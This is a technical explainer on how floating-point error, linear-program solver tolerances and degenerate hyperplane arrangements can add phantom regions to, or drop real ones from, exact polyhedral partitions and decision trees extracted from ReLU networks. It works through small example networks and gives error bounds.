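# Floating-point error and degeneracy in exact polyhedral extraction from ReLU networks

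## What does it mean to turn a ReLU network into an exact partition?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units apply the rectified linear unit, max(0, u), to a weighted sum of their inputs. The rectified linear unit has two straight pieces, so the network computes a piecewise-affine function. The network's input space divides into polyhedra (sets with flat sides), and on each one the output is a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. In principle, a program can rewrite the network exactly, either as a list of polyhedra with one affine map each or as a decision tree. Engineers want these rewritings mainly to prove properties of neural controllers, because control theory already has methods for piecewise-affine systems.

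The programs that convert a network into a partition use rounded numbers, and so does the machine that runs the network. A partition that is exact in theory can therefore omit a region or include one that does not exist, and it can differ from what the network computes when it runs.

### From activation pattern to affine map

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the standard case, the fully connected feedforward network. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a weight matrix Wᵢ and adds a bias vector bᵢ. Each entry of the result is the preactivation of one neuron. In a hidden layer, the ReLU then keeps positive preactivations unchanged and replaces the others with zero. A neuron is active when its preactivation is positive and inactive otherwise, and the activation pattern is the list of these states over all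 hidden neurons.

Once the pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. Let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron of layer i and a 0 for each inactive one. For a network with two hidden layers, the preactivations z₁ and z₂ and the output y are:

- z₁ = W₁x + b₁
- z₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂)
- y = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

Each further hidden layer multiplies the product by another D and another W. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) appends a constant 1 to each layer's vector. This absorbs the biases, so for a given activation pattern the whole network is a single matrix product applied to (x, 1).

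The same formulas give the polyhedron. Each entry of z₁ or z₂ has the form a·x + c, and the corresponding neuron is active when a·x + c > 0 and inactive when a·x + c ≤ 0. Every hidden neuron contributes one linear inequality on the input, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form the pattern's region. For a second-layer neuron, a and c depend on D₁, so its boundary is straight inside any one first-layer region and can bend where it crosses into the next.

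On a neuron's boundary the preactivation is zero, so the neuron outputs zero whether the program treats it as active or inactive. Vincent and Schwager therefore replace > with ≥, which makes every region a closed polyhedron that overlaps its neighbours only in shared faces. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves a general version, in which each of the 2ᴺ activation patterns of N hidden neurons has a (possibly empty) polyhedron in the space of all the network's variables. Projecting the union of these polyhedra onto the inputs and outputs gives the graph of the network.

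### A network worked by hand

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The first layer's preactivations are x₁ and x₂. The third neuron's preactivation is the sum of the first layer's outputs minus 1, and the network's output is twice the third neuron's output, plus 1. So W₁ is the identity, b₁ = 0, W₂ = (1 1), b₂ = −1, W₃ = 2 and b₃ = 1.

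For the pattern in which neurons 1 and 3 are active and neuron 2 is not, D₁ has diagonal (1, 0) and D₂ = 1. The product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ is then (2 0) and the constant is 2·(−1) + 1 = −1, so the output is 2x₁ − 1. The same calculation for all eight patterns gives the full list:

| Pattern (neurons 1, 2, 3) | Inequalities that matter | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | would need −1 > 0: no such input | none |
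| 1, 0, 0 | 0 < x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | x₁ > 1, x₂ ≤ 0 | 2x₁ − 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | x₁ ≤ 0, 0 < x₂ ≤ 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 1 | 2x₂ − 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |

Seven of the eight patterns correspond to regions. The third neuron's boundary follows x₁ = 1, turns diagonal where x₂ becomes positive, and then follows x₂ = 1. In the region 1, 0, 1, the first neuron's inequality x₁ > 0 is redundant because x₁ > 1 implies it. Removing a redundant inequality does not change the polyhedron. The inequalities that remain after all redundant ones are removed define the facets, the flat sides across which a neighbouring region lies.

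In larger networks, most activation patterns are empty, meaning that no input produces them. Vincent and Schwager's program found 166 regions in a randomly initialised network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each, which has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns.

An even smaller network shows that the region for an activation pattern can be nonempty without being full-dimensional. In *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) build the function |x − y| from two hidden neurons with preactivations x − y and y − x. One neuron is active on each side of the diagonal, which gives two full-dimensional regions. No input activates both neurons, so that pattern is empty. Both are inactive exactly on the line x = y, which is a region with no interior. This case is easy to handle by hand, but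 a program needs a rule for it.

### The same object as a decision tree

A tree arises when the neurons' inequalities become questions that a reader answers in order. For the three-neuron network it looks like this:

```
x₁ > 0?
├─ yes: x₂ > 0?
│       ├─ yes: x₁ + x₂ > 1?   yes: 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1   no: 1
│       └─ no:  x₁ > 1?        yes: 2x₁ − 1         no: 1
└─ no:  x₂ > 0?
        ├─ yes: x₂ > 1?        yes: 2x₂ − 1         no: 1
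        └─ no:  1
```

The third neuron appears as three different tests, one for each first-layer pattern that leaves its state open. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives the general construction, which branches on every neuron of the first layer, computes the product matrix for each leaf, uses those matrices to branch on the second layer, and continues in the same way through the remaining layers. The depth of the tree equals the number of hidden neurons, N, so the unpruned tree has 2ᴺ leaves. Aytekin trained a small network on y = x², using leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs, and obtained a tree with 16 leaves. Most of its paths had contradictory conditions, and five leaves remained after pruning.

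Aytekin called the tree an "equivalence and not an approximation", and others have since proved versions of this. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a regression tree with the same output at every real input. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a similar theorem for networks with a single output and uses it to turn learned policies into readable programs. Schlüter and colleagues also proved that the paths from root to leaf divide up the whole input space. Schlüter's later dissertation, *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), makes pruning infeasible paths one of the main optimisations.

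With one input, pruning only requires comparing numbers, but with several, the program has to check whether a set of linear inequalities has a common solution. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, run this check while building the tree. Their algorithm splits a node only if inputs exist on both sides of the neuron's boundary, so it never creates dead branches. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree's size then grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer.

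Their networks choose among discrete actions by taking the largest output, so the tree needs further splits where two outputs tie. Boundaries matter more here than in the plain affine case, because placing an input on the wrong side of one can flip the action from "left" to "right", while a continuous output hardly changes.

### What engineers do with the result

The basic use of an exact partition is safety verification. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a complete list of regions and their outputs lets an engineer confirm that every input-output pair meets a given condition. Within each region, this check involves only linear inequalities.

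For a controller in a feedback loop, the questions also concern how the system behaves over time. Vincent and Schwager compute reachable sets (the states a system can reach from a given starting set), invariant sets (sets of states the system never leaves once inside) and regions of attraction (starting states from which it settles at an equilibrium). One of their examples is an image-based system for steering an aircraft along a runway, which has about 100,000 regions in closed loop. Chang and colleagues found that the tree form made verification up to 21 times faster for a controller that drives an underpowered car up a hill, and up to twice as fast for one that balances a pole on a cart.

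The most recent programs handle far larger partitions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves stability using a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and never increases as the system moves. On each region this function is affine and takes its minimum at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether it is positive. In a speed test on a larger network with eight inputs, the program enumerated 6.3 million regions in under 16 minutes, while two competing tools reached the one-hour limit. All such proofs check one region at a time, so if a region is missing from the list, the inputs in it go unchecked.

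### Floating-point numbers and linear programs

Computers store most real numbers in floating point, as s·bᵉ, where s is the significand (the digits), b the base, usually 2, and e the exponent. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the standard sizes: 52 bits for the significand and 11 for the exponent in double precision, 23 and 8 in single precision, and one bit for the sign in both. The computer rounds a result that does not fit to a neighbouring number that does. The largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation is the unit roundoff, about 1.1e-16 in double precision and 6e-8 in single. Over several operations the error can be much larger, and it depends on their order because floating-point addition is not associative. In double precision with downward rounding, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Preactivations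 near a region boundary are vulnerable to such errors because they are small differences between larger terms.

A linear program maximises a linear expression over all points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. If the polyhedron formed by these points has corners and the maximum is finite, some corner attains it. Extraction programs use linear programs mainly to find out whether a pattern has any inputs and which of its inequalities are redundant. To test for redundancy, Vincent and Schwager write each inequality as a·x ≤ b, remove it, and maximise a·x under the others. If the maximum is at most b, the inequality is redundant. In the region 1, 0, 1 above, x₁ ≥ 0 becomes −x₁ ≤ 0. Without it, the maximum of −x₁ is −1, which is below 0, so the inequality is redundant. For x₁ ≥ 1, or −x₁ ≤ −1, the maximum without it is 0, which exceeds −1, so the inequality is needed. Each test compares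 a maximum with b, and typical solvers compute the maximum in floating point and accept small violations of the inequalities up to a tolerance.

### Three objects behind the word "exact"

The theorems quoted so far concern the ideal network, the function that the stored weights define under exact real arithmetic. Each stored weight is a floating-point number, and hence a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so every inequality and affine map of the ideal network has rational coefficients. Storing the weights at a different precision can change the ideal network. Chang and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that switches action at x₁ = 0.001, which has no finite binary expansion. A single-precision copy of that network has its boundary about 5e-11 higher, so strictly speaking it defines a different ideal network.

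The second object is the extracted partition, the list or tree that a program outputs. Its coefficients come from rounded matrix products, and its regions are those that passed the program's numerical tests. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns every region in the domain of interest. However, their published algorithm also discards any candidate region whose largest inscribed ball has a radius no greater than a small threshold ε, and their proof does not cover that step. The theorem therefore applies to the procedure with ε set to zero and exact arithmetic, and the program's output can differ slightly from that procedure's.

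The running network is the function that given hardware and software compute, with rounding and in a particular order of operations. Take the three-neuron network at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2⁻⁶⁰. In the ideal network, the third preactivation is 2⁻⁶⁰, which is positive, so the neuron is active. If a double-precision program adds x₁ and x₂ first, the sum rounds to 1 and subtracting 1 gives 0, so the neuron is inactive. If the program computes x₁ − 1 first, the neuron is active. The final output rounds to 1 either way, so only the region differs. Szász and colleagues make a similar distinction between the theoretical and the deployed network. They add that the order of operations can vary from run to run on parallel hardware, so one input may have several possible outputs.

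Two kinds of error separate these objects. Extraction error is any difference between the ideal network and the extracted partition, such as a lost region, an invented one or a displaced boundary. Execution error is the difference between the ideal network and the running network. Chang and colleagues propose verifying the tree and keeping the neural network at runtime. This is a sensible division of labour, but both errors then separate the verified tree from the running network. Deploying the tree itself does not avoid the problem, because evaluating its tests and affine maps in rounded arithmetic introduces its own errors.

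The gaps also need separate remedies. Extracting the partition in exact rational arithmetic can eliminate extraction error, but it does not reduce execution error. As Szász and colleagues point out about verifiers in general, checking a network in full precision establishes facts about the theoretical network, and these carry over automatically to the deployed network only if it also computes in full precision.

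## How can a linear-program tolerance create or lose a region?

The linear-program solvers used in extraction typically accept constraint violations of up to one millionth. An error that small hardly matters when it only shifts a boundary, but it can also add a region to the list or remove one. When a region is missing, the program sometimes also misses every region beyond it.

### Three linear programs

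Each neuron's inequality, written as aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, is one row of the linear program, and so is each bound on the input domain.

The simplest of the three programs tests feasibility. It maximises the constant 0 subject to all the rows, and the solver returns either a point that satisfies them or "infeasible". A tree builder that prunes contradictory paths needs this result.

A feasible pattern can still have a flat region, like the line x = y in the network for |x − y|. To check whether a region has an interior, a program computes the largest ball that fits inside it. A ball with centre c and radius r reaches furthest in the direction of aᵢ at the point c + r·aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖, where ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of aᵢ. The ball therefore satisfies row i when aᵢ·c + r‖aᵢ‖ ≤ bᵢ. The lengths are constants, so maximising r under these conditions is a linear program in c and r. If r is allowed to be negative, the maximum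 is positive for a region with an interior, zero for a flat one, and negative for an empty one. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, used this linear program to measure how narrow the regions of trained digit classifiers are. The radius filter of Yarbrough and colleagues solves the same program.

The remaining program tests whether a row is redundant. In *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities from a system*, Fukuda (2004) raises the limit of the tested row k from bₖ to bₖ + 1, leaves the other rows unchanged and maximises aₖ·x. The row is redundant exactly when the maximum is at most bₖ. The version in the previous section removed row k. Keeping it with a looser limit bounds the objective, so there is no "unbounded" result to interpret.

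*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) uses the relaxed test to reduce errors from limited precision. It also proves that in a generic network with d inputs, a region has on average at most 2d facets, regardless of the number of neurons. One of the paper's networks has 8 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, so on average at most 16 of a region's 128 rows define facets. Because most rows are redundant, a row wrongly marked redundant is hard to notice.

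### What a feasibility tolerance measures

Rounding makes even a good solution violate some constraints slightly, so a solver that required exact satisfaction would reject correct answers. The commercial solver Gurobi counts a·x ≤ b as satisfied when the computed value of a·x − b is at most the feasibility tolerance (Gurobi, *Tolerances and User-Scaling*). This tolerance is 1e-6 by default and can be set from 1e-9 to 1e-2 (Gurobi, *FeasibilityTol*). CPLEX has the same default and a range of 1e-9 to 1e-1 (IBM, *feasibility tolerance*). The open-source solver HiGHS has a stricter default of 1e-7 (HiGHS, *Feasibility and optimality*).

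Gurobi's tolerance is absolute and does not scale with the numbers in the row, so no single setting suits all three of these cases. For a row with values around 1,000, a tolerance of 1e-6 is a relative error of one in a billion, which is usually smaller than the error in the input data. For a variable confined to the interval from −1e-6 to 1e-6, the same tolerance is half the width of the interval. For a variable around 1e10, it is finer than double precision can resolve, so any rounding may lead the solver to reject the true optimum.

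HiGHS applies its tolerances differently depending on the algorithm. Solutions from the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the polyhedron, meet the tolerance absolutely. Interior-point solutions that the solver has not moved to a corner, and solutions from its first-order method PDLP, meet some of the tolerances only relative to the size of the problem's data. A redundant row with a large right-hand side bᵢ can then allow larger errors in the rows that matter. Extraction routinely produces such rows, because any neuron whose boundary lies far from the region gives one. With a largest right-hand side of 10,000, the permitted interior-point residual is about 1e-3 instead of 1e-7. HiGHS checks these solutions again using only the relevant rows and may downgrade "optimal" to "unknown", so an extraction program also needs a rule for handling an "unknown" result.

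Gurobi uses the term "gray zone" for points that are slightly infeasible but within the solver's tolerance. The solver may accept such a point, but it does not search for one. If an activation pattern's exact region is empty but some points satisfy its constraints within tolerance, the solver can therefore report the pattern as feasible or infeasible, depending on which points the algorithm visits.

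### A sliver one ten-millionth wide

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to produce all the errors. Let

f(x) = K(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − δ)), with δ = 1e-7 and K = 1e7,

and let the solver's tolerance be 1e-6. The output is 0 for negative x, rises steeply from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = δ, and stays at 1 from there on. The preactivations are x and x − δ, which gives four patterns:

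| Pattern (neurons 1, 2) | Inequalities | Exact region | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | x ≤ 0, x ≤ δ | left half-line | 0 |
| 1, 0 | x ≥ 0, x ≤ δ | sliver of width 1e-7 | Kx |
| 1, 1 | x ≥ 0, x ≥ δ | right half-line from δ | 1 |
| 0, 1 | x ≤ 0, x ≥ δ | empty | 1 − Kx |

The large K only makes the errors visible in the output. K does not appear in the inequalities, so the solver treats the regions the same way for any K.

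#### The phantom region

The constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1e-7 have no common solution, but x = 0 satisfies the first and violates the second by only 1e-7. With a tolerance of 1e-6, a solver that reaches x = 0 accepts it, and the extraction program adds a nonexistent region to its list. Gurobi uses a similar pair, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1e-10, to show that a solver can legitimately report the same problem as either feasible or infeasible. With HiGHS's default tolerance of 1e-7, the violation at x = 0 equals the tolerance, so the final rounding could determine whether the solver accepts the point.

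The phantom region has an affine map, 1 − Kx, that the network never uses. At x = 0 the map gives 1, while f(0) = 0. The tolerance admits every x from −9e-7 to 1e-6, where the map falls from 10 to −9 but f stays between 0 and 1. A safety check that includes the phantom region may therefore report an unsafe output that no input produces. The phantom region doesn't cause a false proof of safety, because the program still checks all the real regions, but someone has to investigate the false alarm.

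#### The lost sliver

For the pattern 1, 0, the ball program maximises r subject to c − r ≥ 0 and c + r ≤ δ. These constraints give 2r ≤ δ, so the largest radius is δ/2 = 5e-8, with the ball centred at the midpoint of the sliver. Software that discards every region with a radius of 1e-6 or less loses the sliver.

Lowering the threshold brings back the phantom because the ball program also has a tolerance, which lets the solver violate each row by up to 1e-6. The reported radius can then reach 1.05e-6 for the sliver and 9.5e-7 for the empty pattern, whose true maximum is −5e-8. When all rows have length 1, a reported radius r guarantees only a ball of radius r − 1e-6, and rounding in the coefficients can weaken that guarantee further. A threshold of at least 1e-6 therefore keeps phantoms out but also rejects real slivers, while a lower one lets some of both through.

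Thin regions also occur in trained networks. Zhang and Wu trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on images of handwritten digits and compared the largest balls that fit inside different kinds of region. Regions that contained a boundary between two classes were usually narrower than regions that contained test images. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales preactivations, gave the smallest radii of the methods they compared. So in these networks, a radius threshold would be most likely to discard regions where the classification changes.

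#### The lost half-line

Some searches move between regions by flipping one neuron at a time. This reaches every region in a generic arrangement, because neighbouring regions differ in exactly one neuron. The example is generic, since its two boundaries, x = 0 and x = δ, are distinct. In exact arithmetic, a search that starts on the left therefore crosses the sliver and finds the right half-line.

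With a tolerance, it may never leave the left half-line. There the rows are x ≤ 0 and x ≤ δ, and the program tests each one with Fukuda's method:

- To test x ≤ δ, it maximises x subject to x ≤ 0 and x ≤ δ + 1. The maximum is 0, which is below δ, so the row really is redundant.
- To test x ≤ 0, it maximises x subject to x ≤ δ and x ≤ 1. The maximum is δ, or 1e-7. This is above 0, so the row is needed, but only by 1e-7.

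A solver that tolerates violations of 1e-6 can return a maximum that is too high by about that much. To allow for this error, a program can keep a row only if the maximum exceeds the limit by more than 1e-6. That rule also makes x ≤ 0 redundant, so the region has no facets left to cross and the search stops after one region.

The result depends on how the program stores the region. If it keeps only the rows it found necessary, it keeps none, and the list gives an output of 0 on the whole line, which is wrong by 1 for every x ≥ δ. If it stores all the original rows, the list covers only x ≤ 0 and has no region for x > 0.

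Leaving out the safety margin can cause the opposite error. The published pseudocode of Vincent and Schwager and of Gaines and Bi compares the maximum with the limit directly. If the solver overstates the maximum by more than 1e-7 when testing x ≤ δ, that row looks necessary. Crossing it flips neuron 2 and leads to the phantom pattern.

Fukuda removes rows one at a time and tests each only against those that remain, so the program cannot drop both. With the margin in place, it still drops whichever row it tests first and keeps the other. If x ≤ 0 remains, the search flips neuron 1 and reaches the sliver. If x ≤ δ remains, it flips neuron 2 and reaches the phantom. An interior test with a threshold of 1e-6 rejects the sliver, and normally the phantom too, so the search again ends where it began.

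With more inputs, two boundaries that nearly coincide in one place may be farther apart elsewhere, and the search can then cross where the gap is wide enough. If the gap stays within the tolerance across the whole domain, the search misses everything beyond the boundaries, including any regions that other neurons create there.

The region counts of Gaines and Bi may contain a mild case of such a loss. For a single hidden layer in general position, a formula gives the exact number of regions. With 16 neurons, it is 697 for three inputs and 6,885 for five. Their search, which flips one neuron at a time and uses Gurobi, found averages of 696.80 and 6,884.87. Each setting had five networks, so the first average means that one network came out one region short. A region too thin for the solver would explain this, although boundaries that actually coincide would also lower the count. Deeper networks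 have no such formula, so a missing region would not show in their totals.

#### Merging near-identical rows

Vincent and Schwager scale all rows to length 1 and delete numerical duplicates before they test for redundancy, and they call this order critical. For example, a program that treats rows differing by less than 1e-6 as duplicates might keep x ≤ 0 and delete x ≤ 1e-7. No near-copy then remains to make x ≤ 0 look redundant. Its relaxed maximum is 1, well above the limit of 0, so the row counts as a facet.

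Crossing the facet then has to flip both neurons, because a rounded version of the rule for coinciding hyperplanes now treats their boundaries as the same one. The search jumps from pattern 0, 0 to pattern 1, 1. There it merges x ≥ 0 and x ≥ δ in the same way, and the final list has output 0 for x ≤ 0 and output 1 for x ≥ 0. Only the sliver is missing, but without it the extracted function jumps at x = 0, whereas the network is continuous.

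### Row scaling, presolve and the solver's own changes

Multiplying an inequality by a positive constant does not change its solutions, but it does change the size of the violation that the solver compares with its tolerance. For example, no x satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. If the second inequality is scaled to 1e-7·x ≥ 1e-7, however, x = 0 violates it by only 1e-7, so a solver with a tolerance of 1e-6 may accept the activation pattern even though its inequalities are a full unit apart. In general, this tolerance admits points up to 1e-6/s beyond the boundary of an inequality whose coefficient vector has Euclidean norm s.

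Short rows also cause errors in the redundancy test, which uses the row as its objective. In the simplex method, the optimality tolerance lets a solver accept a solution as optimal even if the objective could still improve slightly per unit of movement. Gurobi also sets this tolerance to 1e-6 by default. If the objective is 1e-7·x, its slope is below the tolerance, so the solver may stop at the first feasible corner and report a maximum that is far too low. A row that the region needs can then look redundant. Gurobi treats constraint coefficients smaller than 1e-13 in magnitude as zero.

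Neural networks produce rows of very different lengths, partly because of arbitrary choices of scale. A ReLU satisfies K·ReLU(u) = ReLU(K·u) for any positive K, so the example is the same function as ReLU(Kx) − ReLU(Kx − 1). The impossible pattern then requires Kx ≤ 0 and Kx ≥ 1. Every x violates at least one of these constraints by 0.5 or more, so the solver correctly rejects the pattern. The redundancy test at x ≤ 0 also succeeds, with a maximum of 1 against a limit of 0. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore yield different partitions.

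Dividing each row by its length removes this dependence, which is why Vincent and Schwager normalise first. A violation of 1e-6 then means a distance of 1e-6 from the boundary, for every neuron in every layer. Normalisation makes the verdicts consistent but not more precise. In the example, it turns Kx ≥ 1 back into x ≥ 1e-7, so the phantom region reappears.

Lowering the tolerance only shifts the failure to smaller values of δ. At Gurobi's minimum of 1e-9, the example gives the correct result, but the same network with δ = 1e-10 fails. Too low a tolerance can also cause the opposite error. IBM warns that CPLEX may then wrongly report a problem as infeasible, which would cause an extraction program to miss a region.

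Even when a problem is carefully scaled, the solver can affect whether it is reported feasible, because solvers transform problems before solving them. This stage, called presolve, simplifies the problem, for example by fixing a variable at one of its bounds. According to Gurobi, fixing a variable this way forces its tolerance to zero, so the solver can no longer spread a small violation over it. The same problem can then be reported infeasible with presolve and feasible without it. The choice of algorithm can also change the result. Gurobi gives the example x + 10⁸y = −1 with x and y both at least 0, which has no solution. One algorithm may set y = 0 and find x = −1, which is plainly infeasible, while another may set x = 0 and find y = −10⁻⁸, which is within the tolerance.

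Gurobi's guide also shows the effect of scaling on a standard test problem with 975 rows and 2,172 variables. A script multiplied the problem's columns by random factors, which in theory only changes the units of the variables. With factors up to 1,000 in either direction, the solver found the same optimum in somewhat more steps. With factors up to 10⁷, it reported the same optimal value but warned that its solution violated a constraint by 839,220 once the scaling was undone. With factors up to 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded".

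Round-off inside a solver has also produced wrong verdicts about neural networks. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) studied MIPVerify, a verifier meant to decide every robustness question correctly. MIPVerify sets up an optimisation problem that is infeasible if no small change to an input can alter the network's classification. For networks designed to provoke rounding errors, it reported that no such change existed when one did, whether the solver was Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source GLPK.

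The result is several years old and concerns deliberately constructed networks, so it doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary ones. A very small random change to the weights defeated this particular attack. The result still shows that agreement between solvers is weak evidence, since all three were wrong in the same way. An extraction program relies on the same solver output whenever it drops an activation pattern as empty.

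### How large the output error can be

A lost sliver leaves its inputs to a neighbouring region, and the resulting error in the output has a simple bound. Suppose a program assigns a point x to a region P whose affine map is Ax + c, and the distance from x to P is η. Let p be the point of P nearest to x. At p the map is correct, so f(p) = Ap + c. The error at x therefore splits into two parts:

‖f(x) − (Ax + c)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(p)‖ + ‖A(p − x)‖ ≤ (L + ‖A‖)·η

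Here L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs, and ‖A‖ is the same factor for the matrix A. The first term bounds how much the network's output changes between p and x, and the second bounds how much the assigned map's output changes.

In the example, L = K = 1e7, and A = 0 on both half-lines. The middle of the sliver is 5e-8 from either neighbour, so the bound there is 1e7 · 5e-8 = 0.5. The network's output at that point is exactly 0.5, while the neighbours give 0 and 1, so the error equals the bound. This is the largest error if each point is assigned to the nearer neighbour. The merged list instead assigns the whole sliver to the right-hand region, so the error approaches 1 just above x = 0, where an input is almost 1e-7 from the true right-hand region.

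With more ordinary weights, the error is small. If L and ‖A‖ are both 100 and η is 1e-6, the output is off by at most 2e-4, which matters mainly when two of a controller's possible actions are nearly tied.

The distance η can, however, be much larger than the tolerance. With rows of length 1, the tolerance limits how far a point can lie beyond each boundary separately. Where two boundaries meet at a sharp angle, a point can be just beyond both and still be far from the region. For a wedge with angle θ, a point that violates both sides by τ can lie τ/sin(θ/2) away from the tip. At an angle of 0.002 radians, a tolerance of 1e-6 permits a distance of 1e-3, a thousand times the tolerance. Small angles are likely in deep networks, because Zhang and Wu found that the boundaries around a region point in increasingly similar directions in later layers. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during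 training, strengthened the effect, and batch normalisation weakened it.

The bound does not apply to phantom regions, because they contain no point p at which the map and the network agree, so the error has to be traced through the neurons. The phantom pattern marks neuron 2 as active, although its preactivation at x = 0 is −1e-7. In the map, the neuron therefore outputs −1e-7 instead of 0, and multiplying by the output weight of −1e7 gives an error of 1.

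For the lost half-line, the bound holds but is too large to be useful. If the list assigns x = 10 to the region x ≤ 0, then η is 10 and the bound is 10⁸. The actual error is 1, but only because this network is flat beyond δ. If other neurons were active there, nothing in the extracted list would limit the error.

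## What goes wrong when hyperplanes coincide or regions are flat?

In the sliver network of the previous section, the boundaries lie at x = 0 and x = 1e-7, and exact arithmetic distinguishes them. If both lie at x = 0, a search that relies on the boundaries being in general position can fail even in exact arithmetic. Starting on the left and flipping one neuron gives the inequalities x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, which hold only at x = 0. If the search discards that activation pattern because its region has no interior, it never finds the right half-line.

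### General position within a layer and between layers

Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, define general position layer by layer. In d dimensions, hyperplanes form a generic arrangement if any k of them, for k up to d, meet in a set of dimension d − k, and no more than d meet at a point. In the plane, this excludes parallel lines, coinciding lines and three lines through one point. A network is generic if every layer's hyperplanes form a generic arrangement in that layer's input space. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero also violates this condition, because its preactivation is constant and its "hyperplane" is either empty or the whole space.

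Deep networks need a further condition, because a later neuron's boundary can contain an entire cell created by the earlier layers. These cells are the full-dimensional regions of the input space together with their facets, edges and corners. Grigsby and Lindsey call a network transversal if no neuron's preactivation is zero on the whole of such a cell. In a transversal network, a later boundary can cross an edge but cannot contain one or pass through a corner. The three-neuron network worked by hand in the first section satisfies both conditions. Its third preactivation, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, equals −1 at the only corner, the origin, and is not zero throughout any half-axis or quadrant.

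*Local and Global Topological Complexity Measures of ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden, 2022) expresses the same condition through "flat cells", which are cells on which the function is constant. A flat cell in this sense can be full-dimensional, whereas a flat region of a partition has no interior.

A network can be generic and transversal and still have coinciding boundaries. One example adds a fourth neuron, with preactivation ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1, to the second layer of the three-neuron network. In the space of first-layer outputs, the two second-layer lines cross at one point, so the layer is generic, and the new neuron also passes the transversality test. But where x₂ ≤ 0, the term ReLU(x₂) is zero in both preactivations, so both boundaries become x₁ = 1.

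*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) excludes such cases with a stronger condition called supertransversality. Each layer maps its cells into the next space, which the remaining layers also divide into cells. Wherever the image of an earlier cell meets a later cell, the directions within the two must together span the whole space. In the four-neuron example, the quadrant x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 maps onto a half-line that passes through the crossing point of the two later lines. This violates the condition because the half-line and the point together span only one of the plane's two dimensions.

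For networks that are generic and supertransversal, Masden labels each cell with a sign sequence. The sequence has one entry per hidden neuron, which is 1, −1 or 0 depending on whether the neuron's preactivation is positive, negative or zero on the cell. No two cells share a sequence, and the number of zeros equals the input dimension minus the cell's dimension. A full-dimensional region therefore has no zeros, and a facet has exactly one. Replacing that zero with 1 or −1 gives the sequences of the two regions on either side of the facet, so crossing a facet changes the sign of exactly one neuron's preactivation.

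Two regions whose patterns differ in one entry need not share a facet, even in general position. Let the first layer have preactivations x and x + 5, and let a second-layer neuron have preactivation 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 5) + 4, which equals |x| − 1 for x > −5. The second-layer neuron is then active between −5 and −1 and again beyond 1. The patterns on these two intervals, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, differ only in the first neuron, but the intervals are separated by a gap of width 2. Gaines and Bi describe the neighbour graph as joining any two patterns that differ in one entry, and a program that follows this wording literally adds edges between regions that do not touch. A list of patterns without the facets also does not fully describe a partition. Masden gives two networks with the same 17 patterns, counting the sign of the output, whose regions fit together differently, and the decision boundary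 is bounded in only one of them.

### "Almost all weights" and the weights people use

Grigsby and Lindsey prove that almost every choice of weights and biases gives a generic, transversal network. Masden proves the same for supertransversality and adds that, with the weights fixed, almost every choice of biases is enough. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all parameters, as a line has zero area in the plane. A network with parameters drawn from a continuous distribution is therefore degenerate with probability zero.

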